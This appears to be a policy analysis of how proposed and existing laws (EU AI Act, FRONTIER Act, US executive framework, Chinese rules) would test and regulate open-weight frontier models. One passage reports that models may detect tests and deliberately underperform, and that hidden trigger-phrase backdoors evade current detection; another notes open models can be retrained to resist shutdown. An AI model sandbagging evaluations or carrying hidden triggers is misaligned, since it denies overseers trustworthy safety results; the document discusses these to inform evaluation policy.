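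Even with these numbers, a judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be. A one-in-ten chance of 50 casualties is very different from a one-in-a-million chance. The FRONTIER Act uses no numbers. Its standard is whether a developer has adequately mitigated catastrophic risk, which leaves even more to the verifier's judgment. A regulator could make either standard more predictable by publishing in advance which test scores would normally lead to a refusal.

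Besides approving a model or blocking it permanently, the regulator could let the developer offer it as a hosted service without publishing the weights, or require changes and a second test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would add daily fines for developers that don't comply. A developer can meet some conditions, such as better monitoring, after launching a closed model, but must meet all of them before publishing an open model's weights.

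### Government testers or licensed companies

Amuse on X reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models and thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the reviews. Some of its tests would be classified, and it could ask developers for their code, training data and weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would instead license and supervise private organisations.

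Government testers can use classified information about weapons, and a developer can't choose a more lenient tester. But the government may struggle to hire them. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI, the obvious candidate to run the tests, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Officials could also block a release to punish a company they dislike, especially if they don't have to give reasons.

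Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the private model, argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe one testing method. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. But a developer could look for the most agreeable verifier. Anthropic's draft bill would let a laboratory pay its evaluator if the payment doesn't compromise the evaluator's independence. Credit-rating agencies also took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

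Amuse on X suggests several protections, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, regular tests of the assessors and written reasons when a model fails. It also proposes that developers be able to take valid results to a new assessor, so that they don't have to start again.

The case for government testers is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a private verifier wrongly approves a closed model, the government can revoke the verifier's licence and the developer can withdraw the model. Developers can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so revoking the licence only prevents further mistakes by that verifier. Private companies could still run much of the testing, such as standard cyber tests, while a government agency ran the classified biology tests and made the final decision on whether to allow publication of the weights.

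Whoever runs the tests would need methods that mostly don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for going into far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring risk, setting thresholds or building institutions that can do the assessments.

### What a test can miss

Testers have only weeks to find out what a model can do, and users may discover more in the years after its release. A model that fails a hacking task because it manages its time badly may succeed once somebody writes a better program to organise its work. The developer of a closed model can then tighten its filters, but for an open model the regulator has to leave a margin in advance, for instance by refusing models that come close to the limit without crossing it.

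A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model holds back on purpose, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used helps because it rewards the model only for succeeding, but this training can still fail if the model never makes a serious attempt, since there is then no success to reward. Testers with the weights can also examine the model's internal signals, but no existing method reliably finds a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

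Testing every modified version of a model would be expensive. At $10,000 each, testing the 170,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family would cost $1.7 billion. A more practical rule would require thorough testing of the original and exempt modifications that the testers had tried to anticipate. If testers had spent $5 million trying to make a model dangerous, for example, a hospital that spent $5,000 adapting it to medical records wouldn't need another test, but a company that spent $20 million on further training would. This rule would still miss someone who found a cheap method that the testers hadn't thought of, or who combined several harmless-looking versions.

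Alignment results are especially likely to stop being valid once someone modifies the model. Testers may find that an open model follows instructions and accepts being switched off, but a user can later train it to do neither. The test still protects people who use the original version, as most businesses probably do.

### When to release, test or ban

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous and how often the test would detect it. Suppose a safe release is worth 5 units, a dangerous one costs 100, and a test costs 1. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A blocked model is worth nothing and does no harm. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, the expected values are

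- release without a test: 5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p
- test, then release if it passes: 5(1 − p) − 100 × 0.2p − 1 = 4 − 25p
- ban: 0

Testing is better than untested release when p, the chance that a model is dangerous, is above 1.25%, and a ban is better than testing when p is above 16%. With 100 models and a p of 5%, there would be 95 safe models worth 475 in total and five dangerous ones causing 500 in harm. Releasing them all would give a net loss of 25. Testing would cost 100 and stop four of the five dangerous models, and the fifth would cause 100 in harm. The net gain would be 475 − 100 − 100 = 275, compared with zero under a ban.

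The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Testing beats untested release above | A ban beats testing above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.25% | 16% |
| The test catches 50% of dangerous models | 2% | 7.3% |
| The test catches 95% | 1.05% | 40% |
| The test also fails 20% of safe models | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Equivalent foreign releases would cause half the harm anyway | 2.5% | 27% |
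| The developer can withdraw the model, limiting the harm to 20 | 6.25% | 44% |

A better test mainly reduces the need for bans. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 95% barely changes the level of risk at which testing becomes worthwhile, but a regulator can then allow much riskier models to be tested instead of banning them. A test that catches fewer than 21% of dangerous models is never the best choice, because publishing without it is better when the risk is low and a ban is better when the risk is high.

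The last row, for a closed model, shows how much irreversibility matters. With a 3% chance of danger, testing is worth this price for the open model but not for the closed one. This supports treating the two differently, though it assumes that the closed model's developer would notice the harm quickly and act on it.

The example also supports exempting less capable models. A small model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous would be worth about 4.9 without a test and about 4.0 with one. The example is harder to apply to the strongest models because nobody can reliably say whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

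### Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026

Amodei's July statement had only a few sentences on testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers what he calls an early outline of possible legislation. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. His outline has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe in more detail:

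1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, organisations they license, or both would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices.
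4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The July statement proposed only testing before release. Under the new outline, the government could also block training and internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An early decision could save an open-weight developer money, because the developer would learn before paying for the full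 training run that it couldn't publish the model. But early in training, nobody can measure what the finished model will be able to do.

Amodei's second principle does not specify whether government or private testers would do the work. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing but notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release. He doubts that a legal duty would achieve much unless the tests had real consequences. He also thinks companies could game the risk assessments, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate one of its own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that other critics want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead.

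The fifth principle could be a serious problem for open-weight developers. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. If the authorities required companies to protect the weights of every model of that capability from theft, no company could publish them, because publishing gives the weights to everyone.

### Whether an equal test would ban capable open models

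The main objection to testing open and closed models by the same standard is that it would ban open models above a certain capability without saying so, because none could pass. A closed model with strong hacking skills could pass because of its filters and monitoring, while an identical open one failed. Developers of such open models would pay for tests that always ended with release being refused, which is worse than an explicit ban.

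In August, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and that Amodei's July statement didn't explain what should happen then. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 suggests that open models gained those skills in less than two months.

Amodei argued that testing should determine whether open models carry more risk, rather than lawmakers deciding in advance. This is a good approach for biology, where the evidence that models help novices make a virus is still uncertain and careful tests might clear many open models. It is less convincing for hacking, because testers can already predict that an open model skilled at hacking will remain so after somebody removes its refusals.

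Developers could also release a model in stages. They might first offer it as a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only after a second test. Defenders could use the model in the meantime to find and fix software flaws, so a later release would do less damage. This could justify delaying the release of a model capable of hacking instead of refusing it, at least where people update the affected software quickly. But open models are only months behind closed ones, so if the stages took six months, a foreign developer might publish an equivalent model first, and the American one would lose much of its value.

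Safer training could let some models pass without any monitoring. If a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, an attacker might find little to recover from the model. Partial removal may not be enough, though. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were not substantially different from those of a similar model trained without that reduction. More thorough filtering worked in other research, but it has been tried only on much smaller models, and there is no comparable method for hacking.

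A regulator could also approve an open model that adds little to what people can already download. An American company could then publish a model about as capable as K3.1 Pro, even if that model would exceed a fixed limit. The regulator would still need a fixed ceiling to keep the total risk from gradually rising.

The objection is therefore correct about hacking if the standard is fixed and the developer can't remove the skill. Lawmakers who want that result should say so and publish the limit, so that developers know before training which models they can release. Alexander similarly argues that supporters of policies with side effects on open models should admit those effects. A limit that applies only to open weights may look less fair than one test for everyone, but it would be easier to debate and change.

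### Releases from abroad

Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories. Chinese companies published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, and Hot Air says none of them would let Western auditors in. The argument is largely right about embedded evaluators and decisions to block training, since a US agency can't enforce either in China.

Anyone can test weights that are already public, as CAISI does with Chinese models, and can even fine-tune them as an attacker would. But by then everyone else has the weights too. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing its weights, so outsiders had some time to test it, although they couldn't modify it. Bad results couldn't have stopped the release, but they could have helped software companies decide which flaws to fix first.

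In November, Amodei proposed protecting the American lead by cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, in addition to his earlier chip and distillation measures. A longer lead would give American testers more time. If a rival were six months behind, a two-month test would still leave an American developer four months ahead. If the test took nine months, the rival would probably publish a model with the same capability first, so the test would not have protected anyone from it.

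## How current and proposed rules treat open-weight models

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has something close to the mandatory testing that Amodei wants. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most heavily trained models to test them for serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, began in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but developers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

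Every developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. Foreign developers of these models are also exempt from having to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro probably doesn't qualify, because larger companies that sell the model as a service have to sign one.

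The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, based on, for example, its benchmark results or number of users. The developer of a systemic-risk model, open or closed, has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by having testers attack it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need the Commission's approval before release.

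The usual estimate is that training takes six calculations per active weight per token. At that rate, K3.1 Pro would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model, so the heavier duties probably apply to it. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion weights per token and would need about 42 trillion tokens, not counting later reinforcement learning. If Z.ai used much less than that, GLM-5.3 might have only the basic duties until the Commission designated it, even though it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking tests.

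The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law, allows open release even though it asks signatories to protect models from theft. Signatories promise to secure a model's weights until they publish them, but they don't have to secure a model that is less capable than one people can already download. The exemption for less capable models makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but each stronger open release reduces the number of closed models that companies have to protect.

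Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and offering a free download can count as doing so. The Commission could therefore order Moonshot to stop offering K3.1 Pro to Europeans. But it might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few European assets, and a recall order wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

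### The US executive order and the August framework

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme to test frontier models. Companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order also told officials to create a process for deciding which models count as frontier models, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing them.

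The White House presented the resulting framework to technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the framework focuses on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempts open-source and open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, presents the exemption mainly as relief for Chinese developers.

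Both reports describe an exemption for open-weight models regardless of country, so it would cover Amazon's Ergo as well as Kimi K3. Bloomberg's story emphasizes Chinese models because they compete with the companies at the meeting.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The White House had not published the framework when the reports appeared, and The Straits Times noted that it might remain private. It still doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check how officials define an open-weight model or whether a company could volunteer one for testing anyway.

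Exempting open models from a voluntary programme removes no legal duty, but it means government evaluators have no agreed chance to test them before people can download them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the loose approach in early August, saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the one for American brokers, that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews.

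### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a short report at release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and disclose the results of their own risk assessments. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

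SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, but a developer's framework only has to explain how it secures weights it has not released. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which was vetoed. A developer that publishes an honest report saying its open model is dangerous may have met its duties under SB 53, though it could still face a lawsuit if someone got hurt.

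New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law closely follows California's disclosure approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's law is limited to American companies, though a state would find it hard to enforce a penalty against a company in China.

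The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups that bill, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that a federal bill would override.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

That federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It has three tiers of developers, and larger developers would also have the duties of the tiers below theirs. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

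| Tier | Size of the developer | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
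| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

After each report from its verifier, a very large developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk its licence but seldom have to pay damages.

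The bill applies to open-weight models but doesn't single them out for a ban. As in California, publishing weights counts as deployment, and developers have to secure only the weights that aren't public. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had offered a model only as a service and then published the weights would therefore have to publish a new report, including the results of any risk assessments under its framework.

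Developers in all three tiers can publish without permission. A verifier could deliver its report in January, the developer could publish a new model's weights in March, and the next regular report might not come until July. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after such a release, but by then people would have copies. The bill therefore does much less than Amodei's July proposal to ensure independent testing of open models before release.

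The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A verifier must decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, but the bill sets no limit on the acceptable probability of such an incident. Weighing benefits against risk could favour an open model that many people would use.

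The bill is less clear about how to treat existing models. Its definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", so a developer might argue that K3.1 Pro already offers the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information requires the information to be available from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which rules out K3.1 Pro but not a biology textbook. This would stop developers from justifying the release of dangerous information by pointing to each other's models, though the bill leaves open whether they could still do so for practical help with a cyberattack.

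### Emergency orders and copies already in circulation

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, and renew the final order if the danger remained.

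Without a renewal, the two orders could hold back an open model for up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to the shorter estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of the provisional order, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until the final version was issued.

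An order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the text from the U.S. House of Representatives binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who knowingly act together with them. An American developer that received an order after publishing weights would have to take down its download page, and a host working with it would probably have to stop distributing the weights too. A hobbyist with no connection to the developer could apparently keep running the model. Those bound by the order could face fines of up to $10 million a day for violating it, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

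The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent another sudden order like the one against Claude Fable 5 if the government cited such a risk, but officials could still act on other grounds.

The bill can cover foreign companies that do business in interstate or foreign commerce, but its computing threshold excludes the leading Chinese open-weight models for now. It may exclude them for longer than the bill's sponsors intend, because the introduced text lets regulators raise the thresholds but not, as some critics fear, lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a laboratory may be able to build a more dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

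### Trahan's revision and the other proposals in Congress

The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

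Trahan's main change concerns state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary that replaces this with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. For example, a state rule requiring two audits a year instead of one would probably stand.

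This matters to open-weight developers because the original bill would also stop states from requiring certification before release. If federal rules were only a floor, California could require an independent test before anyone published weights. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new ones with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it's unclear whether she has changed the provisions on publishing weights.

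Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator criticised the bill for blocking state laws for three years. The three-year limit comes from a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The bill introduced in July has no end date for its restrictions on states.

Other proposals would affect open weights in different ways:

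- **Hawley–Blumenthal bill.** Its definition of deployment expressly includes releasing an open-source system, as the text on congress.wiki shows. Biometric Update reports that a developer couldn't release a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme, and that fines would start at $1 million a day. Of the federal bills, this one comes closest to requiring a test before open release, but its threshold is also 10²⁶ calculations.
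- **Gottheimer's proposal.** Representative Josh Gottheimer's plan for government reviews is separate from his Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set standards for how organisations use AI agents securely.
- **Warner's framework.** In July Senator Mark Warner proposed a SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process to test and verify models. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That could cover programs that strip refusals from downloaded models. It could also cover the tools that researchers use to study such attacks, unless Congress exempted them.
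- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. Open-weight developers could comply only if the duty, like the one in the final text of SB 1047, stopped at copies they control.
- **Open-Source AI Leadership Act.** This bill would support American open models instead of restricting them. It appears to be the one in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), which describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. There is no sign that Congress has passed it.

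None of these bills has become law. Those that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That should help Trahan, Gottheimer and Warner, and Warner may also become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. But Senate Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

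The new majority has no shared position on open models. Some members prefer disclosure and audits, while others want to pause advanced AI development. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, favours federal safety standards with independent checks. Crowell & Moring expect Democrats to push for frontier safety legislation but consider its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

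### China's support for openness and its power to stop releases

Chinese leaders promote open models but keep the power to restrict them. In July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi asked in the same speech for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise requires the state to give equal emphasis to development and security.

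That regulation mainly covers services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and all covered services have to follow political content rules. The authorities can block foreign services that break the rules. The regulation doesn't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot therefore has duties for its own chatbot in China that don't apply to someone who only downloads K3.1 Pro for private use.

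Webster argues that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to welcome these releases, including the pressure that cheap open models put on American companies' prices.

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone trying to reach many people in China still has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. He thinks officials are more likely to act if open models become a serious cyber threat to China itself.

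Two months after his article, Beijing proposed export controls that support his view that officials had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The controls' threshold of 2 trillion weights would not cover a model the size of GLM-5.3, so it does not correspond to hacking ability either.

### Four developers compared

The table applies these rules to four developers that offer their models in Europe and the United States:

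- A large closed American lab trains a model with 10²⁷ calculations. It passes every revenue and spending threshold.
- An American startup with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. It publishes the weights under a permissive licence.
- Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro, which probably took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations.
- A university group trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations and publishes everything.

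| Rule | Closed US lab | US open-weight startup | Moonshot | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Same as the closed lab | Same, but harder to enforce | At most a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| US voluntary framework | Invited to offer early access | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| California now, New York from January | Framework, reports and incident reporting | None | None | None |
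| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | All three tiers | None | None | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing before release | None | None | None |
| Chinese rules | Apply if it serves the Chinese public | None for publishing abroad | Duties for its public service in China; a licence for similar future models if the export proposal passes | None for publishing abroad |

The EU treats the first three developers most equally, although the duty to reduce risks is harder to meet for the two that can't monitor everyone who runs their models. The university has few duties because its model is small, and a developer whose model took fewer than about 10²³ calculations to train would usually have none.

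In the United States, the developer of the strongest open-weight model available could have no duties under any of the rules in the table. This would make sense if danger closely tracked computing power, but GLM-5.3's hacking skill suggests that it doesn't. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as is likely for a frontier model of 2026, California's rules apply to Mythos Preview but not to GLM-5.3. The FRONTIER Act would widen the difference by also requiring Anthropic to have a verifier.

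If the startup trained its next model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, California would then require a report at release and incident reporting, but no safety framework until the startup's revenue passed $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the startup would need a framework and yearly audits only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. It still wouldn't need a verifier. Amazon is large enough that any open-weight model it trained above the threshold would put it in the top tier.

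The EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act also differ on companies that modify someone else's open model. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the developer of a new model only if its changes take more than about a third of the computing used for the original. The FRONTIER Act would count the original training and later fine-tuning together. If the startup published its 1.2 × 10²⁶ model and a hospital fine-tuned it for a few hundred dollars, the hospital's version would pass the threshold too. The bill doesn't make clear whether the hospital would then be a frontier developer and have to publish its own reports.
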